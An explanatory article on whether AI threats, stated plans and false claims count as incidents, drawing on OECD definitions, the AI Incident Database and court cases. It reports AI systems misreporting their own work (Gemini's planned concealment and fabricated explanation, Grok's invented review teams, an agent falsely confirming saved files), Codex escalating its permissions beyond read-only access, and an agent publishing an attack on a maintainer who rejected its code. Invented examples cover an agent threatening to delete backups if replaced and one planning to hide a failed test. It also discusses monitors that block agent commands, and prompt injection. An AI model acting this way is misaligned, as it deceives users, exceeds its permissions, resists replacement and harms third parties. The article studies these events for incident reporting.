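# Statement-only events in AI incident reporting: when a threat, a stated plan or a false claim counts as an incident

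## What is a statement-only event?

A statement-only event is one in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a threat, a stated plan or a misleading claim but takes no further harmful action. Examples include a chatbot threatening a user and a programming assistant reporting work it never did. The term leaves open whether such an event is an "AI incident", the usual name for the AI failures that databases collect and regulators want reported. The people who run these databases and reporting schemes disagree, mostly because they disagree on whether harm must have occurred for an event to count.

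The disagreement affects a growing number of cases. In July 2026 people reported more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping user control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly double June's figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The figures come from the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Such a total counts lies together with cyberattacks, though a lie may have no effect beyond giving someone a false belief.

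### Incident, hazard and near miss

Many schemes start from a pair of definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, split events by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

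- (a) injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so. Its definition covers the same list of harms as the definition of an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions unchanged.

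Perset and Aranda's clarifications extend the list well beyond physical harm. They place psychological harm under health; damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and misinformation under rights; and financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation under property. A message can therefore, in principle, be enough for an OECD incident, provided that it actually causes one of these harms.

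The near miss, an older idea from industrial safety, falls between a hazard and an incident. The University of Utah's *A near miss*, using the wording of a US workplace-safety fact sheet, defines it as an unplanned event that caused no injury, illness or damage but had the potential to. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

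There is no agreement on whether a near miss involving AI is a hazard or an incident. The OECD's experts first treated near misses as a separate category. Selling a self-driving car with known defects would be a hazard, and the car running a junction without hitting anyone would be a near miss. They later classified near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to determine when a hazard had come close to causing an incident, a change recorded in the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, meaning a condition of the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and a near miss or a harm event follows. They call hazards and situations issues, and near misses and harm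 events incidents. A false claim that somebody catches just in time is therefore a hazard for the OECD and an incident for Wei and Heim. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the boundary of the near miss as an open question.

Statement-only events make the boundary harder to find because, when an AI system threatens to do something and doesn't, people disagree about how close it came. When a car runs a junction, by contrast, observers can see that something dangerous happened and estimate how close the other cars were.

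### Threats, plans and claims

A threat is a statement to someone that the system will harm them or something they care about, usually unless they meet a demand. It can frighten or pressure that person immediately, whether or not the system would have carried it out.

A disclosed plan describes a harmful course of action without making a demand, and it need not address anyone. It matters mainly as evidence of what the system may do later, so somebody should know about it only if it bears some relation to that behavior.

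A misleading claim is about the present or the past, very often the system's own work. It can be false even if no action follows. It does damage when a person relies on it and, for example, skips a check or deletes a backup.

Real cases mix these kinds of statement. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for transcripts of AI systems scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals their users or developers did not intend. In one transcript, Google's Gemini mentioned a user's experience with a software tool, drawing on stored personal information. When the user asked how it knew, its reasoning text contained a plan to conceal the source, and its answer in the same reply was a made-up explanation. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist or that it could not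 access.

"Misleading" here describes a statement's effect on the reader, whatever the intent, so the category is wider than scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model that scored their transcripts to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, so their count left out many false claims that would be statement-only events.

### Four facts that change the judgement

Two events with identical wording can deserve quite different treatment, partly because of who received the words. A user who gets a threat can at least close the program or complain to its maker. A third party may never have chosen to deal with the system and may not know that an AI wrote the message. Sometimes nobody receives the words because they stay in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This text may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and it can't frighten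 or deceive anyone until someone reads it. Some products, however, show users the reasoning or a summary of it.

It also matters whether the event arose in a test or in deployment. In a test, researchers choose the scenario, and critics have complained that some scenarios all but invite the bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave experiments out of their count for a similar reason. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, include them but separate demonstrated capability from realised harm. Of the 487 records in their catalogue, 285 come from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and only 5 of these involve realised harm. The other 202 come from attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involve realised harm. Wei and Heim are less strict, and their opening list of high-profile harms includes a demonstration that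 models are capable of blackmail. A model can also misjudge the setting, as in several of the transcripts from ordinary use, where Gemini's reasoning treated a real user's request as a test.

Another consideration is whether the system had the means to act. A model in a plain chat window can write that it will erase a company's backups, but it has no way to do so. An agent, an AI system that can act through tools such as running code or sending mail, might have the password it needs to erase them. An agent's formal permissions are only a rough guide to what it can do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its chain of thought that it had read-only access, then escalated its permissions and wrote a file. With misleading claims, a statement can be misleading because the system lacks the means to do what it says. Grok, for example, promised to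 pass an edit to a human team it had invented.

The fact observers most often lack is the last one, the reason no action followed. A permission check may have blocked the system, a person may have stepped in, the condition attached to a threat may never have been met, or the model may have moved on to something else and never returned to the plan. These explanations have very different implications for what might happen next time, and definitions of a near miss already differ on which ones count. UTMB's *Near Miss Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical school, covers harm avoided "either by chance or through timely intervention". The OECD's experts, while they still had a separate category for near misses, wanted it to cover only cases where luck, rather than a safety measure, had prevented harm. A plan that a safeguard stopped would therefore count under the Texas policy but not under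 the OECD draft.

### When text is also an act

All of this assumes that one can tell a statement from an action. That is harder than it sounds with agents, because a language model produces text in both cases. An agent acts when the software around the model finds a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, and runs that tool. The same text in a chat reply is only displayed. Whether the text is a statement or an action therefore depends on what software receives it, and a transcript alone may not show this.

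The OECD's definitions do not separate content from decisions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an AI system as one whose outputs, including content, recommendations and decisions, "can influence physical or virtual environments".

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. At that point he could not tell whether a human had told the agent to do it. The owner later shared the agent's instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that these were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour. The post was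 only text, but publishing it was an action by the agent, and it hurt Shambaugh.

An email can raise the same difficulty, because sending a message can also leak data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a prompt injection (a malicious instruction planted in material that an agent reads) that causes the agent to send a user's sensitive information to a third party.

As a working rule for most cases, **an event is statement-only if nothing changed beyond the message and what its reader believes or feels.** A threatening email is statement-only, but a message that leaks data is not, because the recipient now holds something usable, whatever they think of the message. A false claim stops being statement-only once a reader acts on it and a file or money is lost. The reader must also be a person, because if another program receives the text and carries out its instructions,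 the text was in effect a tool call.

The blog post about Shambaugh is an awkward case. Under the rule, it is statement-only because it changed only what people thought of him. It is fair to object that publishing is clearly an action, and the label doesn't make the post harmless. The advantage of the rule is that people can check whether anything changed apart from the message.

Deciding whether an event is statement-only requires checking the system's environment as well as the transcript. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues describe, does this when testing agents. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and its checks inspect the state of the environment after the agent has finished, as well as what the agent wrote. After a threat against backups, investigators can likewise check the backups and the access logs. The agent's assurance that it left them alone would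 be poor evidence, because agents often misreport their work.

### Three invented events

The three events below are invented. They are simple so that readers can apply different schemes to them and see where the results differ.

**Event A.** An agent with access to an organisation's backups tells its operator that it will delete them if it is replaced. The agent does nothing to the backups.

In **Event B**, a coding agent runs a test that fails. The agent writes in its chain of thought that it will hide the failure, but then reports the failure honestly to the user.

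**Event C.** An assistant tells a user that it has saved some files. It has not. The user notices before anything is lost.

| | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | Threat | Disclosed plan | Misleading claim |
| Who received it | The operator | Nobody; it stayed in the chain of thought | The user |
| Setting | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Means to act | Yes, access to the backups | Yes, it writes the report | None needed beyond the claim |
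| Why no harm followed | Unknown | The agent reported honestly, for reasons unknown | The user noticed in time |

All three events satisfy the working rule. Event C is the closest to what a safety engineer would call a near miss, because the route to harm is clear and a person interrupted it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a similar real case that ended worse. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reported saving files to disk when it had kept them only in its context window, the stretch of text a model can work with at one time. The user asked twice for confirmation, and the agent confirmed both times. The software later condensed the context, and the data was lost.

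Event B resembles the Gemini case until the reply begins. Gemini planned the concealment in its reasoning and carried it out in its answer. The invented agent in Event B instead discloses in its report what it had planned to conceal, so anyone who saw only the report would find nothing wrong with it.

Event A is the hardest to interpret. The agent had the access it needed to carry out its threat, but the threat depended on a replacement that may never have been attempted. The intact backups are equally consistent with an empty threat and with a serious one whose condition had not yet been met.

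## When is the statement itself the harm?

A statement can do harm without any further action by the AI system, by frightening its readers, misleading them or changing what they do. The OECD's definition of an incident allows for this. Applying the definition to a particular message requires evidence that someone received it, that someone was harmed, and that the message caused the harm. The kind of evidence needed depends on how the statement leads to harm.

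| Route | Who must receive the statement | Effect to show | Causal link to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | The person who suffers it | Fear or other psychological harm | The message set it off |
| Damage to reputation | Someone other than the person described | Readers think worse of that person or treat them worse | Readers believed the statement |
| Reliance | A person with a decision to make | A loss of money, data or opportunity | Without the false claim, the person would have decided differently |
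| Influence | The person whose conduct changes | A harmful act, towards themselves or others | The system's words made a difference to the act |

Harm from reliance or influence requires the reader to do something, so under the working rule the event stops being statement-only once that harm occurs. Distress and damage to reputation can occur in full while the event remains statement-only.

### Distress

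In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties of ageing. Gemini replied with a message addressed to him alone that called him a waste of resources and a burden on society and asked him to die. Reddy said it scared him "for more than a day", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. His sister, who was sitting next to him, said she had not felt panic like that in a long time.

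The evidence here is unusually good. The AI Incident Database's editors filed the message as *Incident 845*, which links to the public conversation. Reddy, who received the message, and a witness both described its effect. Some users on Reddit and other forums suspected that he had manipulated Gemini into producing it. That would weaken the case, because someone who sets out to get an abusive reply is less likely to be shaken by it. Reddy denies provoking the message. Google told CBS News that the response broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but did not answer specific questions about manipulation.

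It is harder to say how much distress should count. A day's fear is much less serious than an illness, and a database that accepted every upsetting reply would soon fill up with reports of chatbots being rude. But a high threshold also has a drawback, because the same message can affect readers very differently. Reddy pointed out that the message might have pushed someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge". In the OECD's terms, the message could be an incident because of what it did to Reddy and also a hazard because of what it might have done to someone else.

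### Reputation

A false accusation may upset its target even if no one else reads it, but it can damage their reputation only if other people do. The post about Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, was on the open web, where anyone could read it.

In the post, the agent claimed that its code was fine and that Shambaugh had rejected it because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent also accused him of gatekeeping. The agent's account had some basis, since Shambaugh confirms that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. But it left out his reasons, which were that the rule protects volunteers' time and that he had written up this task so beginners could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement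 was too fragile to be worth having.

Shambaugh estimated informally that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent. This measures opinions in comment threads, not lost work or friendships. People generally took the agent's side where someone had linked directly to its blog, and not where they had read Shambaugh's account or the full discussion on GitHub, which hosts the code. That is roughly what one would expect if reading the post changed people's minds, so it makes the estimate more persuasive as evidence that the post had an effect.

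A second set of false statements followed when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that the journalists had used a chatbot that made up the quotations when it could not open the blog. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article.

There is a reasonable case for calling the agent's post speech rather than action. The agent produced words about a person, and any harm they did came through readers' opinions. Shambaugh's files, accounts and authority over the project were untouched. If a human blogger had written the same post, most people would judge it as speech, by whether it was true and fair. And if making text available to a reader were enough to count as action, every chatbot reply would be an action too, and the distinction between speech and action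 would be useless.

The case for counting the post as an action starts with how it reached readers. Unlike a chatbot replying to the person who asked, this agent used its tools to publish an accusation to strangers after a setback. Shambaugh believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The post could also turn up in a search for his name. In passages that jmason (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh expects that a human who found it would be confused, but hopes they would ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was less sure how another AI agent would respond. If an agent screening job applicants read the post and rejected him, the post would have affected him without changing any person's mind.

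Both descriptions are partly right, because publishing was an action that did the kind of harm speech does. The label doesn't affect whether someone was harmed, but it matters for prevention, because an operator can let an agent write code without letting it publish.

The operator of MJ Rathbun had not done so. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine, which kept their own data from leaking but did not protect the people the agent wrote about, and they left it running for six days after the agent's post appeared. 404 Media urges caution about such agents' independence, since a social network supposedly for AI agents had turned out to contain a lot of human activity. Human involvement in the post would change who deserves the blame, but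 not what readers came to think of Shambaugh.

### A false statement that nobody believed

Defamation law covers false statements that harm someone's reputation, and courts have begun to apply it to chatbots. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists the five elements a plaintiff must allege in that state: the statement was defamatory, it reached a third party, it referred to the plaintiff, the third party understood it to be defamatory, and the plaintiff was injured. For certain categories of statement, however, the plaintiff need not prove special damages, meaning specific financial losses.

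A Georgia court had already dealt with a case in which the effect was missing. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts, ChatGPT gave an accurate summary when he pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open documents online. He kept trying, and it eventually invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI.

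In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. First, the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about its limits and OpenAI's disclaimers. Second, Walters had produced no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the output was false or was aware that it probably was, which is the stricter test for public figures. Third, he had conceded that the output did him no damage. He argued that the court should presume damage because the output accused him of a crime, but the judge held that his admission rebutted any such presumption.

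The first ground combines what a reasonable reader would have believed with what Riehl did believe, and the two are worth separating. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the judge separately found that Riehl did not believe the accusation. That finding is more useful for an incident database than the one about a reasonable reader. A credulous reader who ignores every disclaimer and drops a business partner over an invented crime has still harmed that partner, even if a court would hold that no reasonable person could have believed the accusation.

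Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits have little left to decide. Disclaimers may also become less effective over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots and stop checking them. She thinks a claim on Walters's facts would also struggle in England and Wales, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

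*Starbuck* is a later case in which more people read the statements. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements its AI products made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had committed sexual assault and taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google argued that he had not identified who received the statements, but on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck had alleged that two people approached him about things a Google product had told them, and that one of them expressed belief in the riot story. In Walters's case, no reader had expressed belief in the statement about him.

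He also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this admission was unreliable, since most of his complaint rests on the AI getting facts about him wrong. That seems a fair objection, because a precise number from a chatbot with a record of inventing things is weak evidence. Adams was also unwilling to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, his claim that the AI had revealed a built-in bias, though she called the theory "sensational" (Claims Journal, 2026).

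At this stage, a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether he could conceivably win, so her decision is not a finding that Google defamed anyone. Google had also assumed, for this motion alone, that AI output can be defamatory.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes LTL LED v. Google, in which a Minnesota company alleges that a Google tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers then cancelled contracts. The company wants more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026. If the company can prove its account, the cancelled contracts will show when the harm occurred and how much money the company lost, which is rarely possible when the harm is a drop in other people's esteem.

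### Reliance

The customers in that case lost confidence in someone else. A false claim can also directly harm a reader who acts on it, and the clearest ruling on this involved a small sum of money.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months trying to get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

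To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and that the reliance caused a loss. A screenshot established what the chatbot had written. On causation, the adjudicator accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and found the months of persistent emails consistent with that. He awarded the difference between what he calculated Moffatt had paid and what bereavement tickets would have cost.

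Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page that the chatbot's reply linked to. The adjudicator saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Riehl, by contrast, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings and already knew about the lawsuit. How much checking we can expect from readers therefore depends on what they know about the source, and people have less reason to doubt a chatbot that a company presents as customer service.

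Air Canada also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada never explained it. Someone deciding whether to list the case as an AI incident would need to know, because a chatbot that picks prewritten answers may not count as AI, even though it can mislead a customer just as well as a language model can.

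A false claim does this kind of harm only when someone relies on it to make a decision, so months can pass before it does any. The coding agent that twice told its user it had saved some files did harm because its assurances left the user with no reason to make another copy. The same assurances would have done no harm to a user who already had a backup.

### Influence

Moffatt already wanted to fly to Toronto, and the chatbot only misled Moffatt about the cost. In cases of influence, the system's words change or strengthen what a person wants to do. The words need not be false, since encouragement and instructions are neither true nor false. The causal link is therefore harder to prove, because it is no longer enough to show that a person believed a particular claim and acted on it.

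Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in a federal court in California for wrongful death and product liability. The death and the lawsuit are established facts, but the account of the part Google's chatbot Gemini played in the death is the father's, and the court has not yet tested it in the proceedings described here.

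The father alleges that his son, Gavalas, began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary purposes such as shopping and travel planning, then fell in love with it and came to believe it was a sentient being he had to free. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports the further allegation that Gemini persuaded him to stage a "mass casualty event" near Miami International Airport and later to take his own life. The father's lawyers blame Google's design choices rather than a malfunction. They say those choices kept the chatbot in character and fostered emotional dependency. Google responded that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

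Chat logs could settle some of this by showing what Gavalas read and when, whether he did what the messages proposed, and how often Gemini pointed him to help. They might also resolve conflicting accounts of what Google's systems detected. Angelo quotes a passage of the complaint in which the lawyers deny that any self-harm detection was triggered, but AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists an allegation that his account set off 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody intervened. The logs can't directly show what he would have done without Gemini. Close timing and step-by-step compliance would make influence more likely, while signs that he already had similar beliefs or intentions would make it less likely.

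The court might never reach that question. In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google argued that the claims are really about the chatbot's output, and that product-liability claims of this sort have consistently failed because they raise difficult free-speech questions. Google could win on this argument even if Gemini's messages contributed to the death, so a dismissal on this ground should not count as evidence that they didn't.

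In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her teenage son. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her wrongful-death claim to proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Angelo writes that the two companies settled several lawsuits by families in January 2026 and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Such settlements don't establish whether a chatbot influenced anyone.

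Incident records can lose this distinction between allegation and finding. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Implicated in Violent Attacks and Suicide in North America*, an entry in its incident monitor, includes a machine-written explanation that first describes the encouragement as alleged, but in the next sentence states as fact that the chatbot's outputs "directly influenced the user's decision". It then classifies the event as an incident. The death would belong in such a record whether or not the chatbot influenced it, but the influence should be recorded as an allegation until someone has examined the evidence.

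### A threat from something that may not mean it

Gemini insulted Reddy and asked him to die. News reports described the message as threatening, but Gemini did not say it would do anything to him. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as threatening or promising, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as fear. Either can occur without the other. A person may not be frightened by a real threat, and Reddy was afraid even though the message, strictly speaking, did not contain one.

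One can argue that a language model cannot threaten anybody, because a threat, on a common view, conveys an intention to do harm, and a model has no intentions. Google's description of the message as one of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give fits this view, since a nonsensical message conveys no intention. But doubts about intention do not always help the companies. In the Garcia case, the defendants wanted the outputs to be legally protected as speech, but Futurism reports that the judge said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

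A threat does not have to be sincere. A man who demands money and promises to burn down a shop has threatened its owner even if he has no means of doing it and never would. He does intend the owner to take him seriously, and it is an open question whether a model can intend even that. One can reasonably reserve "threat" for statements made with that intention, or apply it to any statement that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat. The second definition suits incident reporting better because the person filing a report can judge how a message reads but cannot establish what, if anything, the system intended.

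Much of the harm to the recipient is the same whether or not the system meant anything by its words. Reddy's fear did not depend on a theory of machine minds. If the operator in Event A cancels the agent's replacement to protect the backups, the organisation has given in to the demand and bears the consequences regardless. A recipient who is convinced that the words are empty may feel no fear, much as Riehl felt no outrage at Walters, but that depends on the recipient's belief about the system, which can be wrong.

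People use a threat to judge whether an attack is coming. In practice, that judgment depends on whether the system's actions tend to match its statements and whether it has the means to act, not on whether it has intentions, because software without intentions can still delete a backup.

Intention does matter for blame, and courts have so far looked for it in companies rather than in their chatbots. The judge in Walters's case asked whether OpenAI had been careless or worse, and the Canadian adjudicator treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Both could therefore decide who was responsible without settling what a chatbot is.

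A statement with a documented effect on someone therefore belongs with harms, even if the system did nothing further and intended nothing by it. If the effect was slight, it should be recorded as slight. Cases with no such effect on record are harder to classify. In Event C, the user noticed the false claim before losing anything, and so was in much the same position as Riehl. Event A depends on whether the threat frightened the operator or changed the organisation's plans, which its description leaves out. In Event B, nobody read the plan to hide the failed test while it could have misled them, so none of the four routes applies. Because nobody was injured, the argument for recording Event B must rest on what the plan indicates about the agent's future behaviour.

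## How do public incident databases classify these events?

The AI Incident Database has collected public reports of AI failures, mostly news stories, since November 2020. Its editors sort them into two tiers, incidents and issues. An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system played an important part. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Editors record what sources allege without judging whether it is true, so a disputed claim about a chatbot's influence can enter the database before any court has examined it.

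### The AI Incident Database's test

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to answer before they create an incident record:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did an identifiable person, institution, property interest or social system suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
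5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

This second version of the guide, dated October 2026, sets default rules that editors may depart from. Its suggested test for causation is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

A threat or false claim with a published transcript easily satisfies most of these questions, since anyone can read the words and see which chatbot produced them. The fourth question is harder. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot reply needs something further to count as an incident, such as a reader who relied on it, a leak of private information, psychological injury or a credible route to harm. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error.

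Once a statement has affected someone, even fairly minor harm can make it an incident, such as brief damage to a reputation or a court filing that a lawyer later corrects. There must be "a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". For example, an invented legal citation is normally a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it with a court, because the court and the other side then have to deal with it.

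The guide also lists material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection:

- thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios;
- general criticism of a product or technology;
- benchmark failures, errors and invented facts that stay inside testing or private drafting;
- security demonstrations that cause no harm and bring nobody outside close to it;
- routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience;
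- stories in which AI is incidental;
- aggregate claims that editors cannot break down into identifiable events.

The exclusions for testing and for security demonstrations cover most of the threats and plans that AI companies report from their own experiments. These exclusions are only presumptions, so a test that leads to a concrete harm can still count as an incident.

### Why the database added issues

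The AI Incident Database at first had only one tier. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the original collection left out some results because they were hypothetical, academic or caused no real harm. Such reports kept arriving, and by late 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that did not meet its criteria but seemed worth keeping.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the issue tier for reports of potential harm without a known incident. They cite at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known misidentification before recording an incident, but rejecting the reports would have left a serious potential harm out of the database.

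The proposal borrowed from computer security, where engineers catalogue a weakness in a program separately from the events in which it does damage, and can fix the weakness before any damage occurs. In a blog post explaining the change, McGregor and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to street signs fooled machine-learning systems. The study did not count as an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability.

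They also had reporting laws in mind. If a country punishes companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company that is unsure whether it has had one needs a safe way to report the event. A tier that doesn't presume an incident lets the company disclose first and settle the classification later, perhaps in exchange for a waiver of penalties. This would suit a company whose agent threatened a customer but didn't act on the threat.

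### What has to prevent the harm

In the AI Incident Database, an event without a victim can be an incident if it came close enough to harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, cite incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. The OECD's experts would class this event as a hazard rather than an incident.

Atherton and McGregor set two conditions for near harm. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something independent of the system must have prevented that harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This exclusion is sensible, since it wouldn't be useful to record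 an incident every time a car automatically brakes for a pedestrian.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that announces or plans something harmful. The agent in Event B, for example, planned to hide a failed test but then reported it honestly. Nothing outside the agent intervened, so under the rule there was no near harm. That seems right if the agent's training made it reconsider. But it might have reported the failure because it suspected that somebody would check, in which case it might hide the next one. The classification is the same either way, and an outside observer usually can't tell which explanation is true.

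If the agent lacks the tool it would need, like a model in a plain chat window, no chain of events has started, so there is nothing to interrupt. But an agent that runs a deletion command and fails because a password has expired has done more than make a statement. The guide's section on security allows an attempted exploit to count as near harm when a real target was in credible danger and "an external intervention, failed step, or independent circumstance" prevented the harm. That passage is about people attacking AI systems, but the same reasoning seems to cover an agent's own failed attempt.

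Monitors are the hardest case to classify. Suppose an agent tries to delete the backups and a second program, which checks each command, blocks it. If the developer built the monitor into the product, the block looks like a safeguard that worked, and there was no near harm. If the customer's security team runs its own monitor, the block looks like an outside intervention, and the attempt could be an incident, even though the agent did the same thing. The distinction is harder to draw because the guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. On that definition, even an employee who reviews the agent's commands might be part of the system, although the worker who cuts the robot's power evidently is not.

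A developer that builds better monitors into its agents will therefore cause fewer near-harm incidents, even if the agents attempt the same things as before. This is reasonable if the purpose is to count dangers that reached the outside world, but it makes the database less useful for finding out what agents try to do.

### How the OECD's monitor labels news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify news events. According to the OECD, the process starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then filters the events involving AI to remove those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o uses a summary of each remaining event to label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

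The models then label each article individually, based on its content. If the article labels differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common article label. For example, if the models first label an event an incident but then label two of its three articles hazards, the event becomes a hazard. The models process about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number classified as incidents or hazards.

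Another model, o3-mini, uses the top three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the type of harm. It also checks whether a new entry is similar enough to an existing one to combine them. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

Each entry includes a machine-written explanation of its label, so readers can see which facts the model relied on and where it went wrong. This is an advantage over the AI Incident Database, where editors' notes are optional. The OECD states that the entries do not represent its official views, so a label is evidence only of how a model applied the OECD's definitions.

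### The same kinds of statement in both databases

The AI Incident Database's record of Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy lists both Reddy and "Gemini users" as harmed. The database's guide encourages editors to list a wider group alongside a named person, so the second entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else received the message.

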